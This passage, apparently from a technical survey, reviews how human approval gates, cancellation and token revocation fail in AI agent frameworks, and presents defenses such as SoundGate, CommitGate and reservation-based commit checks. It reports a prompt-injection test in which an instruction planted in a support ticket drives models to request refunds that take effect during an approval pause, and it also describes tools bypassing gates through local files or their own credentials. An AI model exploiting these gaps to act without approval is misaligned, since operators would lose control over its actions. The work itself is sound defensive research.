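| Rejection after that action | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | No approval gate | Fails |
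| Action repeated on resume | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | – | Fails |
| Effect after cancellation, worker thread | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | – |
| Effect after cancellation, asynchronous code | Passes | – | Passes | Passes | – | Fails |
| Effect after a reported timeout | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes, or refuses the set-up | Passes, but reports late | Fails |

LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the five failures in the top row come from four independent designs. CrewAI requests human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval gate to test. The second row adds little to the first, since a rejection can't prevent an action that has already happened.

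### Four failures in the billing run

Suppose the billing agent's workflow splits into two branches that run in parallel. One deletes the old records if an employee approves, and the other tells a customer that the move is complete.

1. The framework starts both branches.
2. The deletion branch asks for approval and pauses.
3. The other branch hands its e-mail to the mail service.
4. The framework reports that the run is waiting for a decision.
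5. The employee notices a mistake and rejects the deletion. The old records stay, but the customer has already received the e-mail.

The employee couldn't have prevented this by responding faster, because the e-mail goes out before the framework returns control to the program that could deliver a rejection. Khan tested pauses of zero to two seconds in LangGraph, and the parallel action occurred in all 20 runs at each length.

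Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out which parallel actions still occur while a run is paused for approval. Each workflow had three to eight nodes (units of work), including one approval gate and one to three actions. LangGraph runs a workflow in steps. The nodes that are ready run together, and the next step begins when they have finished. The pause blocked later steps but not the step already under way. All 577 parallel actions in the same step as the gate occurred during the pause, while none of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did, and neither did any of the 363 actions behind the gate.

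Resuming a run can repeat an action. For example, a node might create an invoice and then ask an employee whether to send it. LangGraph saves the run's state and pauses the run. When the employee approves, LangGraph runs the node again from the beginning, which creates a second invoice. Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks avoid this by saving the results of completed work for the resumed run, and LlamaIndex avoids it by restoring its record of the run's progress.

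Suppose a write takes three seconds on a worker thread and an employee cancels it after one. The caller receives the cancellation error at once, but the record still changes two seconds later. All five Python frameworks failed this test. Asynchronous code stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tried it, so a developer who replaces an asynchronous tool with a blocking one can break cancellation without changing the cancellation code.

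A timeout can fail in the same way. If the limit is ten seconds and the write takes twelve, the caller learns of a timeout at ten seconds, but the record still changes at twelve. The frameworks differ most in how they handle this case. The OpenAI Agents SDK does not allow its timeout on a blocking tool, so the developer discovers the problem before the run starts. CrewAI makes the caller wait the full twelve seconds and reports the timeout only after the record has changed.

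### How often models trigger the approval failure

When a model chooses an agent's actions, the approval failure can arise if the model requests several actions in the same turn. Khan wrote ten tasks, ran each about 100 times on models from five developers, and counted the turns that combined a consequential call, such as a transfer, with a harmless lookup. Among runs that made the consequential call, the rate of such turns was 14% for GPT-4o, 8% for Llama 3.3 70B, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

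Khan then connected models to a LangGraph workflow, using three tasks that tended to produce such turns. An action occurred during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs.

| Model | Runs with an action during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |

Every run in which the model combined the calls failed. GPT-4o gave similar results with LlamaIndex (121 of 300) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

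These figures probably overstate the danger for a carefully built agent. Khan's workflow puts the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another. If a developer attaches the approval to the consequential tool itself, only the lookup should run before approval in the same turn, because every action behind the gate waited in the random workflows. The risk is greater when a model requests two consequential actions together and only one needs approval.

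On ordinary benchmark tasks, models mostly requested one consequential action at a time. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls by GPT-4o and Claude in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. Of these turns, 71 contained a consequential call (a write), and none of those 71 also contained a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more writes together in 9 of its 52 turns with writes, and Claude never did.

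Whether a model requests several consequential actions in one turn depends as much on the task as on the model. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent, consequential actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both in the same turn in all 500 runs. Such jobs are fairly common in τ-bench, where 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks need at least two writes. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

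An attacker can also make the combination more likely. Khan planted an instruction in a support ticket to issue a refund, and GPT-4o requested the refund together with lookups in 95 of 100 runs. Llama did so in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. Whenever a model requested both, the refund went out during the pause. This workflow also had the approval on a separate branch.

### What Temporal fixes

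A developer worried by these results might use a durable-execution engine, which records each completed piece of work so that a run can continue after a crash. Khan tested one such engine, Temporal. In the resumption test, an activity (Temporal's term for a unit of work that can have outside effects) committed its effect, and the run then paused for approval. Khan shut down the worker program and had a new one replay the run's whole history. The effect occurred only once because Temporal supplied the recorded result instead of running the activity again.

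Recording completed work doesn't help with work still in progress, so the other failures remained. A parallel activity ran while the workflow was waiting for approval, and an activity that had exceeded its time limit still completed its write. Khan had switched off Temporal's automatic retries for the tests. With retries on, a write that finished after its timeout could happen twice.

Temporal can deliver a cancellation to a running activity only through heartbeats. A blocking activity without heartbeats completed its write after the caller had received the cancellation error, while the same activity with heartbeats stopped before writing. The time between heartbeats therefore adds to the time it takes to stop a run.

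### Documented behaviour and implied promises

Temporal's documentation describes its cancellation and timeouts in these terms and doesn't imply that waiting in one branch pauses the others, so Khan doesn't accuse Temporal of breaking a promise. For the agent frameworks, Khan calls the four conditions an implied contract, based on the controls' names, the documentation and published advice to developers. Khan leaves the maintainers to judge whether each failure is a bug.

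It is hard to argue that some of the failures broke a promise the frameworks had made. LangGraph's documentation states that a node restarts from its beginning on resume, so the second invoice is a known hazard that developers have to program around. In the versions Khan tested, LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run. The surrounding program set the deadline, and neither framework had promised to enforce it.

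Khan has a better case on approval gates. LangGraph's documentation describes the feature as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points", which suggests that the whole workflow pauses, and Khan found no framework documentation warning that parallel actions continue. But in the paper's example, an operator requires approval before a refund and expects the refund to wait. It would wait if it came after the gate, as the 363 actions in the random workflows did. An operator who sees a run marked as paused could also easily assume that nothing else is happening, and the tests contradict that broader expectation.

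Public bug reports support some of the findings better than others. Khan found 13 relevant reports from users of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Some describe resumed runs that started again from the beginning, or cancelled work that ran to completion. Five describe the framework confusing parallel approval requests, but none of these describes an action that took effect while somebody was deciding whether to approve it. Khan suggests that operators may not notice such actions. LangGraph's maintainers have an open issue about handling several pending approvals, which they list as an enhancement.

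A framework could meet the broader expectation by holding back every action in a step until a person has decided on all of that step's approval requests. None of the tested frameworks does this, and doing so would reduce parallel work. Khan's alternative is SoundGate, a program outside the framework that must admit each effect before it can occur.

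## Checking authority at the moment an action takes effect

A program outside the framework, such as SoundGate, can stop an effect only if it checks permission late enough. An agent often reads an approval early, works for several minutes and acts at the end. If the owner withdraws the approval in between, the agent still acts on it.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a software deployment in which an agent reads its only approval and prepares the release. The owner then revokes the approval, but the files, the target and the specification stay the same. Before accepting the release, the deployment service checks whether the files have changed. They haven't, so the service installs the software against the owner's policy and reports success.

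Security engineers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) presents the first study of such gaps in AI agents, with a benchmark of 66 tasks. Its three defenses were rewriting prompts, monitoring the checked data for changes, and fusing tools so that the check and the use happened together. Combining all three reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. Monitoring the files wouldn't help in the deployment, because only the approval changed.

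### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization. At the commit point, the service that makes the effect permanent must confirm up to five kinds of evidence. It always needs a grant and a binding, and it needs the other three only if its policy requires them.

| Evidence | What the service confirms | In the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact effect | The owner hasn't revoked the approval |
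| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The files are the version that the owner approved |
| Dependencies | Earlier steps have finished | The required tests are complete |
| Binding | The request matches the approved effect | The release has the approved content and target |
| Eligibility | This part of the run may still act | Nobody has cancelled this branch of the run |

All the evidence has to belong to the same justification. If $J$ stands for a justification and $s$ for a kind of evidence, the rule is

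$$\exists J\;\forall s:\ \text{valid}(J,s), \qquad\text{not}\qquad \forall s\;\exists J:\ \text{valid}(J,s).$$

The weaker condition on the right can produce an approval that nobody gave. Suppose an owner approves a change to a support ticket while the ticket is at version 7. An edit then moves the ticket to version 8. The owner gives a second approval for version 8 and later revokes it, but leaves the first in place.

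A service that checks each kind of evidence separately finds that the first approval is live and that the second matches the current version. It therefore allows the change, although the owner has no live approval for version 8. Checking signatures doesn't help, because both pieces of evidence are genuine and current. Santos-Grueiro solves this by labeling every piece of evidence with the justification it belongs to and refusing to combine evidence from different justifications. The first justification then fails because its premise doesn't match the current version, and the second fails because its grant isn't live.

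The rule also lets work continue when one of several approvals lapses. If two managers have each approved the same change and one withdraws, the other's approval is enough. Santos-Grueiro found the ticket error only in constructed cases, so it is worth designing against but isn't known to have caused incidents.

### Why the check and the write must be one operation

Even if the service checks just before the write, authority can be revoked between the two, just as a lease can expire if its holder freezes after checking it. The service has to check and write in one atomic operation, which other operations can't interrupt. A database can do this by locking the approval and the record, checking both, writing and then releasing the lock. A revocation then either comes before the check and prevents the write, or waits until the write is complete.

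The same gap can cause harm even when nobody revokes anything. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives an example in which a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits and two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit. Both checks pass before either transfer goes through, so the team ends up spending 11. Human review lengthens the gap, and other agents can spend the remaining credit while somebody considers the request. One lock for the whole system would prevent this, but a pending approval could then hold up unrelated work. Peng and Wu's design instead protects only the data each decision depends on.

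A lock can't easily cover an approval and a record that belong to different services. Santos-Grueiro instead uses a reservation, a short-lived permission for one exact write. The approval service checks the justification and issues the reservation with the record's version, an expiry time and a single-use number. The service that holds the record then checks the reservation, marks the number as used and performs the write, all in one transaction.

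Santos-Grueiro tested this with 300 requests to a ticket service whose approvals came from a separate service. The ticket stayed at version 7 throughout. Within each combination, all 15 runs had the same result.

| Approval | No check | Ticket version only | Recheck, then write | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still valid | Writes | Writes | Writes | Writes |
| Revoked before the last check | Writes | Writes | Refuses | Refuses |
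| Revoked after a successful check | Writes | Writes | Writes | Refuses |
| Replaced by a fresh approval | Writes | Writes | Writes | Writes |

In these tests, every revocation came before the approval service had issued the reservation. Revoking access after that doesn't cancel the reservation. In a separate test with a simulated clock, a reservation issued at tick 10 and valid until tick 12 still worked after a revocation at tick 11. If a reservation lasts $\tau$ and each clock is within $\varepsilon$ of the true time, the write can come up to $\tau + 2\varepsilon$ after the approval service's check. In the billing run, a revocation would leave about two one-second reservations usable, compared with 120 calls under a one-minute lease.

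Very short reservations can expire before legitimate work finishes. On two cloud machines, 16 workers writing to different tickets completed about 97% of their writes with 100-millisecond reservations and all of them with one-second reservations. When all 16 wrote to the same ticket, only one succeeded each time, because its write changed the ticket version specified in the other 15 reservations. Longer reservations can't prevent this conflict, so an orchestrator should avoid giving several sub-agents the same record.

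### What the advisories and tests show

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws that the makers of three agent products had since fixed. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the agent did, so faster revocation would not have prevented the problem. For example, the agent OpenClaw showed people a command but left out some of its arguments, and Claude Code installed the latest version of a plugin from a branch when the user had approved a particular older version.

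In the other five, something changed after the approval. In one case, OpenClaw ran a script that somebody had rewritten after a person approved it. In another, the operator tightened the policy while an approved action was queued, and the action ran anyway. The advisories show that both kinds of failure occur in real products, but 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the failures are.

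A more careful model can't solve this problem alone. The LangChain framework, for example, lets a model read a ticket and request a change, later collects a person's approval, and then makes the change without checking permission again. In 23 runs with five models, Santos-Grueiro invalidated the permission between the request and the write. LangChain made all 28 requested writes, and the models couldn't have noticed the invalidation because they had no turn before the write. In matching runs with Santos-Grueiro's program CommitGate in front of the tool, CommitGate refused all 28.

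In a test with the coding agent OpenHands, three recent models prepared software releases whose approval the owner had silently revoked. A service that checked only the files published all 12 releases, while one that also checked the approval published none. Ordinary performance scores can fail to reflect such violations. On three τ-bench tasks, Santos-Grueiro revoked an account's permission just before the first change, and four of the five models made the change in every run. The benchmark's official scorer gave all 12 of those runs full marks.

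CommitGate and the scoring program applied the same rule, which makes the perfect refusal rates less impressive. The tests still show that the rule can work inside existing frameworks without blocking everything. In another LangChain test, the models attempted 131 writes, and the service made all 62 that had a current approval and refused the other 69.

Sixteen of those refusals came from an overly broad rule. The policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so changing a field the model had never read could cause a refusal. In a separate test, services refused all nine harmless cases when they compared one version number for all their data, but allowed all nine when they compared only the facts relevant to each effect.

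CommitGate's first check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler program that checked the same evidence. The extra time went to labelling and selecting justifications. The whole process of checking, issuing a reservation and writing took 47 to 57 milliseconds, about a tenth of the half-second between calls in the billing run.

Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, tested what a check needs to cover when an action takes effect. Shu took 10,302 actions that an agent had proposed and changed the circumstances of some, so that 4,403 were no longer permissible. A check at the time of the proposal let all 4,403 through. When the check ran as the action took effect, checking only the action let 61% of them through, and checking only the authority let 39% through. Checking everything together at that point let none through and still allowed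 all 5,899 valid actions.

Shu's full check did worse on a test suite by other researchers, where it let through 25% of 2,560 attacks. Many of those attacks exploited facts that the check didn't include, such as where a piece of data had come from. Even a service that checks at the right moment can fail to refuse an effect if nobody has listed the relevant facts beforehand.

### SoundGate

SoundGate, the program Khan presents in *Stop Means Stop*, checks less. It keeps track of cancelled runs, human decisions and completed effects, but doesn't check whether the facts behind an approval have changed. The developer puts a small wrapper around each tool. Before the tool acts, the wrapper sends SoundGate the run's identifier and a key that names the effect, such as "refund for order 512". SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

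1. If an operator has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released an effect with this key in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the effect, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after a release, so if a worker thread keeps running after a cancellation, SoundGate rejects its write. When LangGraph repeats a node after a pause, the second invoice has the same key as the first, so SoundGate rejects that too. If the wrapper generates a new key each time the framework repeats the work, SoundGate can't recognise the duplicate.

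Khan connected SoundGate to all six frameworks from the earlier tests. In the five with approval gates, it prevented every failure Khan had found there. In CrewAI, it prevented the late effects after cancellations and timeouts, although the caller still had to wait past the deadline. Of the 1,200 runs with live models, 215 had produced an action during the approval pause without SoundGate, and none did with it.

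To test whether SoundGate would interfere with legitimate work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench tasks with automatic approval. SoundGate released all 20 writes, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds and a maximum of 3.3. Human approval would add the time a person takes to decide. In a separate test, saving each decision to disk before replying, so that a crash can't erase it, took about 7 to 11 milliseconds. If SoundGate is down, the wrapper does not carry out the agents' actions.

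SoundGate holds only the effects that the developer has marked as needing approval, so the rest of a run can continue while an approval is pending. In the earlier example, where a customer receives an e-mail while an employee considers a deletion, the e-mail would still go out unless the developer had marked it too.

SoundGate also leaves a smaller gap between check and use, because it releases an effect and the tool then performs it separately. If the tool freezes after the release and an operator cancels the run, the tool can still act when it resumes. If the tool crashes instead, the effect may never happen, because SoundGate will treat another attempt as a duplicate. An atomic check inside the billing system would avoid both problems for billing records, but SoundGate also works with services the operator can't change.

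### Effects that bypass the gate

CommitGate and SoundGate protect only effects that pass through them. Security engineers use the term complete mediation for the requirement that every effect pass through a check. Khan's Python wrapper is 22 lines long, but the developer has to find every tool that needs it, and any tool they miss acts without a check.

An agent can get around the gate by editing local files. For example, changing a configuration file can alter what another program does without a network call. Khan tested an unwrapped tool that tried to write a file, contact another program on the same machine and create shared memory. All three attempts succeeded until Khan applied an operating-system filter that blocked them. Linux can also limit a tool's writes to one folder, but the operator then has to make sure that no other program acts on the files there.

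A tool with its own credentials can also bypass the gate, as the mail worker could in the billing run. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) requires the operator to list every credential, address and process that could cause a protected effect. Their program successfully checked all 39 items on its list, but it can't find a route that somebody left off. When they deliberately used a route outside the protected system, the change went through.

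An operator can reduce this dependence on a perfect list by restricting network access. Khan used two Linux mechanisms to let a tool's process connect only to SoundGate, so a tool missing from the list produced a network error instead of an unchecked effect. But a restricted tool can't reach the mail service even after an approval, so a trusted program outside the restriction has to send the e-mail.

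Outside services may not offer the checks that a gate needs. Tong and colleagues want a service to refuse a write if the record has changed, and to recognise a repeated request and return the original result. If a reply gets lost, replacing the request safely also requires a way to cancel the original permanently and confirm that it had no effect. The payment company Stripe offers enough of this for their tests. In 30 races between confirming a payment and cancelling it, the cancellation took effect every time and the customer paid nothing. The e-mail service Resend keeps request keys for only 24 hours, so repeating a request after that could send a second e-mail.

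If a service lacks these features, AID-Guard can still send a request, but it won't retry one whose outcome is unknown. A revocation can't recall a request that AID-Guard has already submitted. In the current prototype, these precautions add a median of 3.9 seconds to each action, a delay that would be hard to accept in the billing run. The delay comes mostly from repeated checks and saving to disk.

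A call can leak information even when it changes nothing. *Ghost Tool Calls* (2026) examines agents that save time by making calls before they know whether they will need them. It points out that an outside service can record a request as soon as it arrives, even if the agent later abandons that line of work. If the billing agent looks up a customer's name with an outside address service, that service has the name, and a later refusal cannot undo the disclosure. The commit point for such calls is the moment of sending, so the gate has to check read-only requests as well as writes.

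## Delivering a user's revocation to every gateway

A gate that checks permission before each effect can still let a revoked run proceed if the gate's information is out of date. When a user withdraws access, the revocation starts at one server and may have to reach many gateways.

Suppose the employee who connected the billing agent opens the account settings and clicks "remove access". This sends a revocation request to the authorization server, the program that issues tokens under OAuth. The agent usually holds an access token, which it presents with every call, and a longer-lived refresh token, which it uses to get a new access token when the old one expires.

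The authorization server can cancel the refresh token by itself, because no other program accepts it. Some access tokens are handles, random strings that a gateway can interpret only by querying the authorization server, so the server can cancel them by deleting its record. Others are harder to cancel because they are self-contained. They carry the agent's permissions and an expiry time under the server's signature, so a gateway can check them without contacting the server. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains that in Microsoft's identity service this leaves a gap in which a revoked token still works.

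In the billing run, the agent can't renew its self-contained token after the user revokes access, but it can keep using the token until it expires fifty minutes later. A handle can also keep working after revocation if the gateway has cached an earlier decision to allow it.

### Revoking a token and asking about it

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request that an application, here the orchestrator, can send to an authorization server to revoke its own token. The server checks that the token belongs to the sender and then invalidates it. Servers must support this for refresh tokens, but support for access tokens is only recommended. A server that supports both should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant when it revokes a refresh token.

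Status code 200 confirms the revocation, although Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that some servers may receive it later than others. After a 503, the orchestrator must assume the token still exists and may retry later. Repeating the request is harmless because the server also returns 200 for a token that is already invalid. But a gateway that checks self-contained tokens by itself receives none of these messages.

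*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) lets a gateway check a token by sending it to the authorization server, which replies that the token is active or inactive. If the gateway checked on every call, the billing run, at two calls a second, would cause 7,200 checks an hour. Reusing each reply for 30 seconds would cut this to about 120, but could allow 60 calls after the user clicks to revoke access. The specification forbids reusing a reply past the token's stated expiry and suggests that highly sensitive systems not reuse replies at all.

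If the gateway's query about a token or the reply is lost, the gateway must either refuse the call, which stops legitimate work during an outage, or allow it, which may let a revoked token through.

Short-lived tokens expire on their own, so gateways don't need a revocation message. The delay is however long the token has left. Microsoft gives the example of Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, where tokens generally last an hour and the service may take up to an hour to react when a user's account is deleted.

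### Sending the news to gateways

The authorization server can also notify gateways of a revocation directly. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) describes how one system can send signed security events to another over an agreed stream. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines events for this framework, including "session revoked". This event can apply to one session or to every session that matches a combination such as a user and a device. It can also include the time of the revocation, so an operator who receives it late can work out which calls came after the revocation.

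The OpenID Foundation approved both specifications as final in September 2025 (OpenID Foundation, 2025). A further profile, meant to help different companies' products work together, isn't final yet. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group decided in September 2026 to revise it and restart the review.

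The sender can push events to a receiver, or the receiver can poll for them. *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, Jones and colleagues) recommends that the receiver check the event, store it and reply with code 202 before doing anything else with it, so that the sender isn't kept waiting. After that reply, the receiver can't count on getting another copy. In *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, 2020), the sender buffers events until the receiver collects and acknowledges them. The sender can deliver an unacknowledged event again, but may discard events that nobody collects. Here too, the receiver should acknowledge an event before acting on it.

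An acknowledgement under either method therefore doesn't show that any gateway has changed its behaviour. It also doesn't commit the receiver to act, because security events "are not commands". Whether they are treated as information or orders depends on the deployment.

A stream can also fail before an event gets that far. The sender may drop events while a stream is paused, and keeps none while it is disabled. It may pause, disable or delete a stream after a period of inactivity, and receiving pushed events doesn't count as activity, so a receiver that only listens can lose its stream. Some streams carry events only about users whom the receiver has added. Since revocations are rare, a receiver may be unable to tell a broken stream from one with no events to send. Tulshibagwale and colleagues therefore let the receiver request a test event. An orchestrator should request one regularly,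 although the test covers only the path to the receiver, not the path from there to the gateways.

Microsoft uses this approach in its continuous access evaluation system. It aims to respond in near real time, but Microsoft warns that an event may take up to 15 minutes to spread. A 15-minute delay would allow 1,800 calls in the billing run.

Others besides the employee may want to withdraw access. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for a security tool or a company's login service to have an authorization server revoke all of a user's tokens. The server must cancel the refresh tokens and make the user log in again before it issues new ones. It should also cancel access tokens, but the draft lets the server report success without doing so, because cancelling self-contained access tokens may be impossible. The success reply, code 204, means only that revocation has begun.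 The server can optionally send a "session revoked" event later to report that it has finished.

Stopping one agent this way would probably end all the user's other sessions too. The method also isn't a standard. Parecki's draft expired in August 2026 and has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards.

| Method | What receives the news | How soon | If a message gets lost |
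|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth revocation request | The authorization server | Immediately, apart from delays between its own machines | The orchestrator gets no confirmation and asks again |
| Introspection | Each gateway that asks | At the next call, or when a remembered answer lapses | The gateway must refuse or guess |
| Short-lived tokens | Only the authorization server, which stops renewals | At expiry | The token still expires |
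| Shared signals | Each receiver on a stream, which must then tell its gateways | When the event arrives and the gateways apply it | The sender can retry until the receiver acknowledges; a later loss may go unnoticed |
| Global Token Revocation | The authorization server, at another system's request | Refresh tokens first; access tokens perhaps only at expiry | The caller gets no 204 and can ask again; the completion notice may never come |

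### Six stages of a revocation

These replies confirm different things, and an orchestrator may mistake any of them for the end of the job. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the path into six stages:

- C0: the issuer has recorded the revocation.
- C1: the sender has stored a signed event in its queue.
- C2: the receiver has acknowledged the event.
- C3: the receiver has verified and stored it.
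- C4: every gateway has stored the refusal and returned a receipt.
- C5: no effect has occurred through any of these gateways during a stated period after the revocation.

In these terms, OAuth's 200 response indicates C0. The 202 response to a pushed event indicates C2, and also C3 if the receiver follows the rules.

Liu and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only C0 to C3 cannot know whether a revocation is complete. Two cases can have identical records up to C3. In one, every gateway receives the refusal and blocks the agent's calls. In the other, the receiver can't reach one gateway, which still accepts the old permission and lets a call take effect. The observer sees the same records in both cases and must give the same verdict, either wrongly calling the second revocation complete or failing to recognise that the first one is.

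The proof is short, but it matters because receivers acknowledge at C3 under the delivery standards, so a system that follows them correctly can still report success too early. To avoid this, the observer can collect evidence from the gateways and the effects, or rely on a stronger assumption, such as that gateways refuse calls when they lose contact.

Liu and colleagues built a monitor that uses the first approach. The operator lists the gateways, the expected calls and the period to watch. The monitor then reports that the revocation is complete, partly enforced, violated or impossible to judge from the evidence. If a call gets through, the verdict stays "violated" even if a receipt arrives later. The monitor made no errors on eight constructed cases, only one of which was complete. Treating C3 as completion wrongly passed the other seven, and treating C4 as completion wrongly passed five.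 Even a correct "complete" verdict covers only the listed gateways and calls, so an unlisted gateway could still accept the old token, much as an unlisted tool could bypass SoundGate.

### A receiver cut off from its gateways

Liu and colleagues rented 16 cloud machines to test the gap after C3. Eight ran gateways, and the others ran the identity server Keycloak and its database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, a program that made the calls, and a controller that created the fault. Each receiver was responsible for four gateways.

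In each trial, the test logged a user out of Keycloak, which pushed a "session revoked" event to both receivers. The test then sent 225 calls through the gateways, each of which would create a file or add a database row. In the fault condition, a firewall rule stopped the second receiver from contacting its four gateways but left everything else connected. That receiver still stored the event and replied with 202. Liu and colleagues counted the new files and database rows directly instead of relying on the gateways' reports.

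| Condition | Calls that took effect, in each of 30 blocks | Total in 30 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | 0 of 225 | 0 of 6,750 |
| Second receiver cut off | 112 of 225 | 3,360 of 6,750 |
| After repair | 0 of 225 | 0 of 6,750 |

Repeating the whole experiment on newly set-up machines gave identical counts. The zero counts after repair help locate the fault because they show that the gateways could still enforce the revocation once they received it.

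The failure share of 49.78% results from the test's layout, which divided the calls almost evenly among eight gateways. The four gateways that lost contact were due to receive 112 of the calls. If the second receiver had served only two gateways, about a quarter of the calls would have gone through. The experiment measures what happens once this fault occurs, but can't show how often it occurs in real systems. The 30 identical blocks also add little statistical evidence, because nothing in the design allowed the count to vary.

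The gap also appeared with a different policy engine on a single machine. Liu and colleagues blocked updates to the part that controlled file access. All 112 file calls took effect, while the part that controlled the database refused all 113 database calls.

They also tried polling. The second receiver's gateway allowed calls until the receiver polled and applied the event, after which both gateways refused all 225 calls. But polling can't recover a pushed event that the receiver acknowledged and then failed to pass on, because Keycloak treats that event as delivered. A useful repair mechanism has to respond when a gateway doesn't send a receipt.

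### An agent that could choose its next call

The 225 calls were a fixed list, whereas a real agent reacts to errors. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an unmodified agent from MCPMark, a benchmark of tasks with MCP tools, on GPT-4.1 mini. It attempted ten file and database tasks, twice in each condition. After the agent's first tool call, the test held back the result, logged the user out and waited until both receivers had stored the event. Then it let the agent continue.

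When the revocation was delivered normally, 17 of 20 runs made further calls, 31 in total. The gateway refused them all, and they had no effects. When the handoff was blocked, 18 of 20 runs made further calls, 344 in total. The gateway allowed them all, and they caused 145 effects.

No call succeeded in the first condition and every call did in the second. That comparison is stronger than the ratio of 344 to 31, which doesn't measure how much safer enforcement is, because an agent has reason to make more calls when they succeed and may give up when they are refused. The agent was also poor at its tasks. Only 4 of the 60 runs passed the benchmark's check, even counting those with no revocation. An ineffective agent can still do damage with an old permission, but a test of one small model on ten tasks is weak evidence of how many effects a current agent would cause.

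### Two targets that the designs missed

Liu and colleagues had also hoped to show that better delivery could close the gap with acceptable overhead. They simulated ten methods on 1,000 gateways and set limits in advance, including a maximum average of 8.1 messages per gateway. The most promising design combined push with repair, which let gateways also get the revocation event from one another or from a shared log.

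When the simulation blocked pushes to 20% of the gateways, the repair design let through 0.877 calls per gateway after the revocation and used 8.001 messages. Polling a log every ten seconds used only 6.001 messages, but let through 50.549 calls. When the simulation blocked half the pushes, the repair design let through only 1.663 calls, but it needed 9.501 messages and so missed its target. Whether missing the target matters depends on how much of a burden each message is. For the billing run, preventing about 49 calls per gateway would justify using 3.5 more messages than polling needs.

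Push without repair failed at the 20% level because a fifth of the gateways never received the revocation. A 60-second expiry also failed, because the test required explicit notice to each gateway and evidence for an audit, and expiry provides neither. That result doesn't show that expiry is unsafe. Asking the issuer before every call and refusing the call on an error took 600 messages per gateway and blocked a fifth of legitimate access.

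The other prediction that failed was that risk-aware scheduling would reduce both a measure of harm and the number of unauthorised effects by at least 30%. When Liu and colleagues tested this on records from 204 benchmark runs, both were slightly higher than with a uniform schedule. The uncertainty was large, so the result doesn't show that risk-aware scheduling is harmful, but it gives no reason to adopt it.

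### Push for speed, expiry for a limit

If a revocation never reaches a gateway, only the token's expiry stops the agent's calls there. Pushing revocations to gateways can therefore shorten the usual delay, but it can't limit the maximum delay.

Microsoft makes this trade-off in Continuous Access Evaluation, where tokens can last up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). Microsoft reasons that longer-lived tokens can make applications more stable without weakening security, because security events and policy checks now trigger revocation. Office 365 IT Pros cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good.

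In the billing run, suppose a pushed event normally takes one second to reach the gateway, one event in 100 gets lost, and the employee clicks at a random point in the token's life.

| Arrangement | Average calls after the click | Most calls after the click |
|---|---|---|
| One-minute token, no push | 60 | 120 |
| One-minute token with push | About 3 | 120 |
| One-hour token, no push | 3,600 | 7,200 |
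| One-hour token with push | About 38 | 7,200 |
| 28-hour token with push | About 1,010 | 201,600 |

The loss rate is invented, but the last column doesn't depend on it. Push lowers the average in every case and leaves the maximum unchanged. With the 28-hour token, almost all of the average comes from the one event in 100 that gets lost. A system that must guarantee a limit therefore needs a short expiry, and it also needs push if it should stop quickly.

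A short expiry also supplies the kind of assumption that Liu and colleagues' proof leaves open. If the authorization server refuses renewals from the moment the user clicks, and every gateway checks the expiry itself, then no gateway can accept a one-minute token after a minute plus the allowance for clock error. The orchestrator doesn't need receipts to confirm this, but it still has to check the billing system's records for late effects, because the expiry doesn't show what happened during that minute.

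With a short expiry, as with heartbeat credentials, an outage can stop legitimate work. Receipts from gateways are still useful with a short expiry. When all of them arrive, the orchestrator can notify the employee within seconds that the gateways are refusing calls. A missing receipt identifies which gateway to isolate before the token expires.

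## Revoking sub-agents, queued jobs and shared workers

Even if every gateway refuses the billing agent's token, other programs can use their own credentials to continue work that the agent started. The orchestrator has to find and stop that work, which is hardest when the program doing it also handles work for someone else.

### What outlives the main process

Tokens, queue entries and other carriers of a run's authority differ in what they can do after the main process ends and in what it takes to close them. The table applies Zhu and Wang's requirements to the billing run.

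| Carrier | What it can still do | What closing it takes |
|---|---|---|
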